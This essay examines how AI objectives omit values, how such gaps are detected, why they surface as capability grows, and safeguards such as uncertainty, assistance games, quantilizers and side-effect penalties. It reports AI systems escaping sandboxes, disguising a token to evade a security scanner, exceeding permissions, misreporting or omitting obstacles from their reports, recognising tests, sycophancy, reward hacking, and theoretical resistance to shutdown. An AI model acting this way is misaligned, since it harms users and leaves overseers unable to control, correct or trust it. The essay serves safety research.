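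One way to look for gaps is to compare the inventory with a list of human values. Huang and colleagues did this with lists by the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Milton Rokeach, and every entry seemed to have an equivalent. This is mildly reassuring, but some matches are loose. For example, the researchers paired Schwartz's "stimulation" with values including "intellectual curiosity and exploration" and "playfulness and humor". A model could be curious and playful in conversation and still rate replaying one perfect experience forever as acceptable.

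An inventory can also show a gap where there is none, because a value may not have come up. To protect users' privacy, the researchers removed anything that appeared in only one or a few conversations, so the rarest values would be missing even if they had come up.

The opposite error is more serious. Suppose consent matters in 5,000 conversations and a model takes it into account in 50 of them. Consent would appear in the inventory, even though the model overlooked it 99% of the time. Someone could discover this by counting the conversations in which consent mattered, but would do so only if they already suspected a problem.

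Comparing Claude's values with those users state would depend less on already suspecting which value is missing. Huang and colleagues also extracted 2,483 values that people stated explicitly, and examined how Claude responded to them. It often echoed "authenticity" and responded to "deception" with "honesty" and "harm prevention". If users kept raising a value that Claude neither echoed nor addressed, that would suggest a gap, even if no psychologist had listed the value. This comparison would still miss values that people leave unsaid, such as the one behind the dinner host's objection to secret recording.

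Huang and colleagues' method might miss values that Claude doesn't recognise, since Claude did the labelling. They warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness. The method also needs many real conversations, so developers can't use it before they release a model.

### Making models choose

A model can mention a value without giving anything up for it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) therefore made models choose between values. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values from Huang and colleagues' inventory and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one request, a user about to present to a board wants a paragraph with no caveats guaranteeing that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs.

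They gave more than 300,000 such scenarios to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 according to how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores. At least two models differed substantially in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in over 70,000.

Disagreement among models was a useful sign of flaws in a specification. Three AI judges checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's *Model Spec*. By majority vote, they found fault with all five answers in 0.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. In some scenarios, the document's principles conflicted, so a model that refused a risky request failed to assume good intentions, while one that complied broke a safety rule. The percentages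 are uncertain because any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time.

Cases where the models' answers differed but the judges passed them all may reveal more about missing values. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused, and the judges found both responses compliant. Someone who thinks a frightened person deserves more than a refusal can find a gap in the specification by comparing these answers, even if they didn't suspect one beforehand.

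This method can detect a missing value only if some models have it and others don't. Suppose six models score 6 on a value and six score 0. The standard deviation is 3, twice the researchers' threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement. If all 12 score 0, the standard deviation is 0, and the method doesn't flag the scenario. It can also miss a gap in a single model, since eleven scores of 5 and one of 0 give a standard deviation of about 1.4, just below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing smaller groups of models and by looking for single models that differ from the rest. The search for single models found clear misalignment in every model.

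Models quite likely share gaps, because developers train them on much of the same text. The stress-test scenarios also started from values that Claude had already expressed, so a value that Claude never expresses could not be one of the two values in a scenario. Stress tests can therefore find unsuspected gaps in one model or one document, but they are poorly suited to finding a gap that every model has.

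### When no known value explains a correction

People can sometimes reveal a missing value without naming it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a way for a robot to detect when this happens. Like earlier methods, theirs identifies which of the robot's hypotheses best explains what a person did, but it also checks whether any of them explains it well.

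In a simplified version of their example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model includes two features people might want to minimise: the cup's height above the table and its closeness to the laptop. The robot can take three routes.

| Route | Height | Closeness to laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A: low, over the laptop | 0 | 1 |
| B: high, clear of the laptop | 1 | 0 |
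| C: high, over the laptop | 1 | 1 |

A woman guides the arm along route C, which is worse than A on height and worse than B on closeness. She chooses it because it keeps the hot coffee away from her body, and the robot has no feature for that distance.

The robot gives each route a cost, which is a weighted sum of the two features, and assumes that people tend to choose cheaper routes. The probability of a route is e^(−β × cost), divided by the sum of the same expression for all three routes. The number β measures how closely the person's choices follow the supposed costs. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is large, she nearly always takes the cheapest route. The robot then works out how likely route C was under each explanation. (The weights for "both equally" are about 0.71 each, so that every set of weights has the same overall size.)

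| What she is supposed to care about | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height only | 33% | 21% | 0.7% |
| Laptop only | 33% | 21% | 0.7% |
| Both equally | 33% | 20% | 1.4% |

For every set of weights the robot tries, her choice is most likely if she ignored them (β = 0). Had she taken route A, "height only" with β = 5 would have given that choice a probability of 99%. If the robot starts with all nine combinations equally likely, one trip along route C raises the probability that β is 0 from 33% to 61%, and five trips raise it to 91%. But somebody who takes the same odd route five times is probably not choosing at random, so the better conclusion is that the robot's list lacks a feature. The robot can then stop and ask her what she wants.

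A robot that assumes its features are complete will learn the wrong thing. In one example, a person turned the cup upright, but the robot's only feature was height. It kept adjusting the weight it gave to height, and its movements began to oscillate.

A brief push contains less information than a whole route, so the robot compares the force of the push with the smallest force that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose a downward push of 3 units would have lowered the cup just as far, but the person pushed with 5 units, partly sideways. The extra force suggests that the person was trying to change something other than the known features.

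Bobu and colleagues tested the inference on demonstrations from 12 people. When they asked people to avoid the laptop, which the robot knew about, the robot was highly confident in the right explanation for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation. But when the person started in a different position, some routes that avoided their body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded from those routes that people cared about the laptop. A known feature had hidden the missing one, much as the end of the level hid the coin in CoinRun.

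This method is hard to scale up. If each feature can have ten different weights, a robot with three features has 1,000 combinations to check, and one with 20 has 10²⁰. Faster approximations reduce this problem. More fundamentally, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, a robot with more features can more easily find some combination of weights that roughly fits whatever a person does. The gap then looks like a slightly clumsy demonstration, until the person has given so many demonstrations that no single combination fits them all. A language model can represent almost any reason a person might have, so it could find an explanation for almost any correction. The method also requires someone to watch what the robot is doing and object.

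A robot that has noticed a gap still has to learn what is missing. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person teaches the missing feature directly by guiding the robot's arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. This takes some effort. In an experiment in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a simulated person gave ten such demonstrations for each missing feature.

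In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a language model proposes features that the robot may lack, and the robot checks whether adding them explains the person's demonstrations. This could uncover a concern that neither the designer nor the user had mentioned, as long as the language model proposes a matching feature and the concern affects the demonstrations.

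Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, address a different gap, in which a feature is on the robot's list but people have neglected to teach it. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may move it past a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot detects the variation, reports that it is uncertain about the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that take the laptop into account. These show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just concentrating on the cup. But the robot can ask only about features on its list, and the number of combinations that might have been neglected doubles with each extra feature, reaching more than a billion with 30 features.

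### Goals missing from a request

Requests to language models also often leave things out. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) imagine a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The chatbot pays immediately from the customer's current account, and the customer is charged overdraft fees. The customer had assumed that the chatbot would schedule the payment for the end of the month and use a credit card.

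To test whether models can detect such omissions, they generated 500 planning problems in five settings, including stacking blocks and directing rovers. Each problem had two to six goals, some of which they removed from the version given to the model. The model also saw the plan the user expected it to follow, which was based on mistaken beliefs about the starting conditions. It had to work out the user's full set of goals.

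None of the models asked a question unless told to. Without questions, Qwen3.5-27B did best, identifying exactly the missing goals in 56% of the rover problems it completed. Gemma-4-26B did so in only 8% of satellite problems. The researchers then told the models to ask questions, which another AI answered as the user. Gemma's success rate on the block problems rose from 18% to 55%, but Qwen's on the rover problems fell to 52%.

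The improvement may overstate what the questions achieved, because the simulated user sometimes listed all the goals. At other times it gave wrong information. Questions also made the models more likely to add goals that the user didn't have. Qwen did this in 11% of its answers without questions and 36% with them, and Gemma in 17% and 33%. An assistant that invents goals for its user could cause as much trouble as one that overlooks real ones. Both models are fairly small, and stronger ones might do better.

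The experiment also guaranteed that there were missing goals to find. Each was part of the result the user's plan would have produced, and the simulated user knew them all. The bank's customer could likewise have mentioned the credit card if the chatbot had asked. A value that the user had never thought about would not show up in a plan or an answer.

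## Why might a gap show only after the AI has become more capable?

Every method of looking for a missing value examines an AI as it is now. An AI can lack a value for years without doing harm, because it can't yet do the things the value would rule out.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to shorten its waiting list. The AI's objective is to minimize the average wait, and it gives no weight to how many patients get treated. It chooses whichever of the following actions reduces the average wait most, out of those it is able to carry out.

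| Action | Ability required | Average wait | Patients treated per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the calendar alone | None | 12 weeks | 1,000 |
| Fill cancelled appointments | Reading the calendar | 10 weeks | 1,050 |
| Double-book patients who are unlikely to turn up | Forecasting | 7 weeks | 1,150 |
| Talk patients out of treatment | Persuasion | 2 weeks | 600 |

Suppose managers use an AI system to shorten patients' average wait for treatment. A system that can only read the calendar fills cancelled appointments, and a better one also predicts who won't turn up. Both shorten the wait and get more people treated, so the managers have good reason to think the average wait is a good measure. Then they install a model that can hold a persuasive conversation, and it shortens the wait by talking hundreds of patients out of treatment. The objective had omitted treatment from the start, but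 the harm began only when the system gained persuasion as a new option. The recommendation website, by contrast, did harm by continuing a tradeoff that had once been worthwhile.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats a specification as defective if at least one of the highest-scoring courses of action available to the AI is unacceptable to people. An omission therefore does not by itself make a specification unsafe. The hospital's objective passes this test while double-booking is the highest-scoring action available, but fails once the AI can score higher by persuading patients. It would pass again if the managers let the AI edit the calendar but not contact patients.

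Sienicki and Sienicki also show that extra options can never lower the best score an AI can get on its objective, as long as the old options remain available with no added penalty. This guarantee doesn't extend to anything the objective leaves out. The hospital's managers could see the average wait fall with every upgrade, including the last one.

### Sudden falls in simulation

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic study of this effect in small reinforcement learning agents. The researchers built nine flawed rewards across four simulations: motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each flawed reward, then scored them on the true one. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand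 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No fall |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Abrupt fall |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No fall |
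| COVID-19 | Political cost ignored | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Fall, but not abrupt |

One of the abrupt falls happened where cars join a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their car before the junction and left it there, which kept the average speed higher but meant the car never completed its journey. For example, suppose 19 cars are travelling at 100 km/h and one wants to join. If joining slows the 19 to 95 km/h and the new car averages 60, the average across all 20 is 93.25 km/h. If the new car stays stopped, the others continue at 100 and the average is 95 km/h.

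The COVID-19 proxy is a clear case of a missing component, because it counted infections and the severity of restrictions but ignored political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues scored this as worse because people may resent restrictions when they see few signs of disease, but some people would prefer this policy anyway. The diabetes result is open to a similar doubt. The larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the overall cost went up. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might not consider that a worse outcome.

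Only one of the four proxies that gave something too little weight led to a fall in the true reward, compared with four of the other five. This fits Grace's suspicion that slightly wrong weights are less dangerous than omissions, but the researchers chose the nine flaws themselves, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often real designers would have this problem. Training time also mattered, not just network size. With the Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement, larger networks caused no fall, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

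Checking the proxy beforehand would not have revealed most of these problems, because in most cases it had a strong positive correlation with the true reward. Agents still increased the proxy at the expense of the true reward.

Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect trouble by comparing each new agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already judged acceptable. With this method, nobody has to name the missing value. A detector that guessed at random would rank a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 50% of the time. In the COVID-19 simulation, one detector did so 45% of the time and another 88%, and every detector did poorly on at least one of the five tasks. Someone who didn't already know which agents were bad could not have told which detector to trust.

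The abrupt falls support the warning in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can foresee when an objective will go wrong. The paper also makes the stronger claim that severe harm is plausibly the default if optimisation continues. The four proxies that caused no fall as networks grew are a reason to be more cautious about that claim, although even larger networks might have exploited them. Sienicki and Sienicki take the more moderate position that greater capability can reveal both better solutions and new ways to exploit a bad objective.

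### Flattery in GPT-4o

Evidence from commercial chatbots is messier because developers change many things at once. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

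The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose an honest answer scores 5 on the main signal and 6 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 3 and 9. If ratings are given half the weight of the main signal, the honest answer wins by 8 to 7.5. If they are given equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 12 to 11.

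OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its *Model Spec* discourages it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the good results against the testers' unease and released the model.

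After two days of monitoring use and feedback, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

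Calling this a missing value is an interpretation, since the value was in the written specification and the arithmetic above describes a wrong weight. OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), comes closest to describing an omission. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records whether someone likes an answer now, but doesn't measure whether they will be glad next month that they took its advice.

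The case is also an imperfect example of greater capability exposing a gap, because the main change was in what OpenAI rewarded. It is better evidence that a fault can go undetected in every formal test and become obvious within days of wide release.

### Agents that stopped giving up

An internal OpenAI model from 2026 fits the hospital example much better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that restricts access to outside systems. They stopped and returned to the user when they hit its limits, but the new model often kept looking for a way out.

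In one test, a model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its entry to GitHub. Earlier models had not found a weakness and gave up on submitting, so a test that checked only whether they stayed inside the sandbox would have passed them.

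In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A security scanner blocked it after spotting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

One reading is that the earlier models also lacked respect for the limits of their authority, but were too weak for the gap to show. OpenAI's findings complicate this reading, because its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Forgetting an instruction is a different fault from giving it no weight. But forgetting does not explain the token incident, because the model knew it was evading the scanner.

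Similar behaviour led OpenAI to cancel a release in September 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It could continue without asking permission, sometimes using unsafe outside tools. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Internal tests found these problems before the planned October launch.

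Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete, but that the company found it hard to make a model persist through obstacles without also exceeding its permissions. This suggests that the model gave authorisation some weight, but too little compared with finishing the job. Here too, calling the problem a missing value is an interpretation, and calling it a wrongly weighted value is perhaps more natural.

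Later releases show that the trade-off is not fixed. *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, October 2026) reported that the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra scored 15 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a benchmark of professional work. It was also more likely to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than the earlier, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are mostly OpenAI's own, and they concern faults the company was already looking for.

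The evidence on the flagship model is more mixed. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score may mean developers are losing ground, which is plausible but can't be established from the unchanged score itself.

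### Why late discovery costs more

By the time a gap shows in a capable AI, more people may depend on it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand asked for advice on a serious decision, that would be half a million people a week. OpenAI could restore an older model, but it could not undo a resignation or a quarrel that the newer one had encouraged.

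Other people can also copy an AI's work before anyone intervenes. OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorised contest entry on GitHub, but competitors had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. This did little harm because the entry contained only a better way to train a small model. If it had contained someone's medical records, closing it would have been just as ineffective at stopping them from spreading.

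Capable agents can also act faster than people respond. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a separate incident on 20 September 2026, in which an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. At one action a second, an agent could take 9,000 actions in two and a half hours.

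The same problem occurs on a longer timescale if new capabilities reach users faster than developers can assess them and prepare a response. Sienicki and Sienicki note that this mismatch does not by itself make a system unsafe, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. For example, the hospital's ban on contacting patients would work against a persuasive AI even if nobody had foreseen what it would say. But the ban would also have to withstand an AI that was better at finding ways around it.

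Repairs also become more disruptive as an AI becomes more capable. After its agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks, the journalist Seetharaman reported. It paused training of its most capable systems again after the incident on 20 September, and Bloomberg reports that the company resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. A company with less money, or a government that relied on the system for defence, might be less willing to stop.

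The most serious problem would arise if the AI resisted correction. GPT-4o had no control over its replacement, but agents like those Byrnes describes would have little reason to welcome correction and might try to avoid shutdown or retraining. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that strong optimisation systematically favours such resistance, because controls rule out some high-scoring actions.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept only conditionally that an AI would have reason to resist changes to its goals. Resistance can help an AI achieve its objective if that objective is fixed and makes no allowance for authorised changes, but a different objective could favour cooperation, and a trained system may not follow its objective perfectly. The model that disguised the token was evading a control to finish a task, not protecting its goals from change, but it did show the kind of skill that resistance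 would require. Designers who want to repair a gap late therefore need an AI that will still let them, which is the purpose of corrigibility.

### Would gradual progress give enough warning?

One might reply that each generation of AI is only somewhat more capable than the last, so a gap should first cause small failures, which developers can notice and repair before the next generation arrives. OpenAI makes a similar case for releasing models in stages. It says no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company should start with a few users, watch closely and be ready to pause.

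OpenAI's long-running model is a good example of this working. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that can interrupt a run. The monitor follows the entire run because a sequence of actions can be unacceptable even if each step looks fine. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the following weeks.

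One of the supposedly minor misses was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on the machine. The command had no effect only because it timed out. Still, it is far better that OpenAI learned about the problem from a small internal trial than from 500 million users.

Harm can rise suddenly even when capability grows gradually. Pan and colleagues enlarged their networks step by step, but in four cases the true reward fell abruptly. Someone watching the motorway agents would have seen each one merge a little better than the last, until one stopped merging. The diabetes agents became more expensive gradually, which would have given their designers more time to respond.

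Steady progress can also outpace safeguards if it continues long enough, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, though safeguards with a large margin might be sufficient even when progress is fast. The risk depends on whether people can recognise and repair a gap before it becomes dangerous. OpenAI had a clear rule against leaving the sandbox and a record of the model breaking it, but people rarely have such clear evidence that a value has been left out.

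An early warning also helps only if people recognise it. The hospital's AI might begin by persuading a handful of patients to cancel their operations, and some of them might thank it. Their ratings would be good and the waiting list would be shorter. The managers would realise what was happening only if someone checked on those patients a year later.

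## How can a designer guard against omitting a value nobody thought of?

Designers can't add a value to an AI's objective before anyone has thought of it, but they may be able to build an AI that does little damage when a value is missing. The AI could stay uncertain about what people want, optimise less strongly, or refer to people's values indirectly instead of following a list. Designers could also make sure they can correct the AI later.

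### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants her robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so her objective doesn't mention lava. When Rob later comes across lava, it might drive straight through if it takes her objective literally.

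Inverse reward design treats the objective written by the designer, Alice, as evidence of what she wants. She chose it because it produced good behaviour on her training maps. Those maps had no lava, so an objective that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour. Leaving lava out of the objective therefore doesn't imply that it is harmless, and her robot, Rob, should be unsure how bad it is.

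Uncertainty alone would not keep Rob off the lava. Suppose Rob loses 1 point per step, the direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, and the way round takes 10. Rob thinks the lava could be worth −100, 0 or +100 points, with equal probability. The average is 0, so a robot that maximised its average score would take the direct route, which averages −4 rather than −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have Rob compare the worst plausible score for each route. This is −104 for the direct route and −10 for the way round, so Rob goes round.

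In simulation, a robot using this method reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain type. The method also helped in a harder version, where the robot received 50 raw readings per square, none of which stood for lava. Both the cautious robot and a literal one did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it could label some of the lava as a target.

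A robot using this method avoids everything unfamiliar, so it will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer about unfamiliar things. They also point out that the robot can't learn the true objective if none of its hypotheses are close to that objective. For instance, if Rob scored terrain only by a weighted sum of its red, green and blue, probably no set of weights would express what Alice wants.

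An omitted value may also be at stake in a situation that looks familiar. A lifelike doll would seem familiar to a robot whose sensors registered only smiles and cheerful voices. And the method assumes that Alice was right to be satisfied with what happened in training. If the recommendation website had been harming its users' wellbeing unnoticed during testing, its AI would take the designers' satisfaction as evidence that the harm was acceptable.

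*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies similar pessimism to language models. The language model writes several answers, and the method lowers a reward model's score for any answer unlike those the language model typically gives. The tests used mathematics and reasoning problems, which have checkable answers, so they don't show whether the penalty would protect a value that the reward model lacks.

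### Learning the objective from people

An AI can also learn what people want while it works for them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a human and an AI receive the same reward but only the human knows what earns it. The AI has to infer this from what the human does.

This gives the AI a reason to accept objections. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 points to its user and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 7 points on average. If the AI lets the user veto the plan, and she does so only when the plan is bad, the average rises to 9. But if she would also veto half of the good plans by mistake, consulting her is worth only 4.5, and the AI does better by ignoring her. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also warns that such an agent may disregard a shutdown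 command from someone likely to choose badly. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance agent will shut down when it should under four conditions, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger one in a version of Minecraft, a block-building game. The assistant helps someone build a house without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans the person is following. It predicts which blocks the person wants and what they will do next, then uses those predictions to plan its own actions. If it builds the walls too high and the person removes one block, it removes the other extra blocks.

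Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions that person took from 245 to 179. Human players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitation and 4.0 for an experienced human player.

There are many possible goals, but all of them are arrangements of blocks. A player might also want to place the last block herself, and the assistant can't represent that wish. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant has completed a task described in writing, but they have not tried it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient ways for the human and the assistant to learn good strategies, which makes larger games more practical but doesn't help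 designers choose which goals to include.

### When the right hypothesis is missing

An AI can't be uncertain about a value it has never considered. If every hypothesis Russell's assistant considers concerns only its owner's convenience, delaying the plane may be a good idea under all of them. The assistant would then have no doubt about the delay, and it might dismiss any objection as a mistake.

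In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that receives orders, infers what its owner wants, and does whatever seems best by that estimate. It never follows an order that none of its hypotheses about what the owner wants can justify. If this robot knew only about height and the laptop, it would not have obeyed an order to take route C from the woman who guided the robot arm that way to keep hot coffee away from her body.

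Milli and colleagues found that robots lacking features people cared about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that followed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did well. They therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. But Bobu and colleagues found that a robot with more features can more easily explain away a correction. Extra features may therefore make a gap harder to detect, though they also make the robot more likely to obey while the gap goes undetected.

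Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period. The robot obeys the first ten orders, say, and calculates how often it would have done the same based on its own estimate of the person's preferences. If the orders and the estimate often disagree, the robot is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. This improved the results when features were missing, without making them worse when none were. The method works only if the missing value affects the orders people give during the trial.

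*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can have the same effect as a missing hypothesis. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human values. In one robot in ten, a misplaced sign turns the −50 into +54 in its calculations. For half of these faulty robots, the risky action is actually worth −50, so 5% of all robots lose 50 points, an average loss of 2.5 points per robot. The other robots can't offset this loss, because no action earns more than 2 points.

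An off switch makes no difference if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because a faulty robot estimates that continuing is worth 54 points. Carey finds that a robot hard-coded to obey the switch can achieve an average score of 0.9, but the average becomes negative again if the robot can bypass the switch. He argues that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small part that engineers can check, and should work even when the rest of the system is wrong about human values.

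### Optimising less

If designers can't make an objective complete, they can limit how hard the AI pursues it. Cross and colleagues recommend this in response to their results on catastrophic objectives, and give the quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, as an example. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that designers trust, such as the plans competent people would make. It ranks these actions by its objective and chooses at random from the top 1%, say, instead of always taking the best one.

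Suppose one in a million trusted plans would cause some terrible harm. In the worst case, the objective ranks all of these plans in the top 1%, where they make up 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% can therefore make any harm at most 100 times as likely, even if the designers don't know what the harm is. This helps protect values that nobody lists but most people respect out of habit. Few people planning a dinner party would secretly record their guests, so a quantilizer that imitated them would rarely do so either.

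The guarantee is weak if the harm is common among trusted plans. If 5% of them violate a value, the limit is above 100% and offers no protection, so a quantilizer based on Roman plans might well use slaves. Risk also accumulates over repeated decisions, so 10,000 decisions with a one in 10,000 chance of harm each would cause the harm once on average. And if a harmful plan takes two steps and the AI quantilizes each separately, the plan could become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely. Designers can avoid this by having the AI choose whole plans, but then they need a trustworthy distribution of whole plans.

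The same limit applies to good plans. If only one trusted plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it, which would frustrate people who want AI to do what humans can't.

Researchers have tested a related idea on language models and on models that control robots. A simple way to improve a model's output is to generate *N* options and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest. As *N* grows, the chosen option is more likely to be one whose score is too high. "Soft" selection instead picks at random, giving each option a probability proportional to e^(*β* × score). If two options score 0.9 and 0.8, the first is picked 55% of the time when *β* is 2 and 83% when *β* is 16. Unlike a quantilizer, soft selection still gives the highest-scoring option the highest probability, even among the best options.

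*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on robot-control models with 75 options at a time. No value of *β* was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the method "a modest mitigation". It cites earlier work in which similar hedging reduced reward hacking in language models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) simplifies such hedging by drawing the number of options at random, so developers have one setting to tune instead of two.

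### Penalising side effects

Another way to hold an AI back is to penalize it for changing things unrelated to its task. Its score is the value of the task minus *λ* times the size of its side effects, where *λ* sets the weight of side effects. This is a practical approximation of keeping every unmentioned attribute fixed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved would be safe.

Suppose that, for Russell's assistant, delaying the plane is worth 10 points and changes 200 people's evenings, while sending an apology is worth 6 and changes 2. If *λ* is 0.1, the delay scores −10 and the apology 5.8, so the assistant apologises. If *λ* is 0.01, the delay scores 8 and the apology 5.98, so the assistant delays the plane. If *λ* is 4, even the apology scores −2, so the assistant does nothing. The designers could start with a high *λ* and lower it until the assistant became useful, without having thought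 of airline passengers in particular.

Designers still have to decide what counts as a change, and a list of important changes could leave out the thing they overlooked. Counting every physical change would avoid that, but would treat ruining someone's evening the same as disturbing a patch of dust. Some researchers instead penalise an AI for changing its own ability to achieve a wide range of other goals. Breaking a vase would count, because the AI could no longer do anything that needs the vase. Secretly recording dinner guests would hardly count, because the AI could still do almost everything it could do before.

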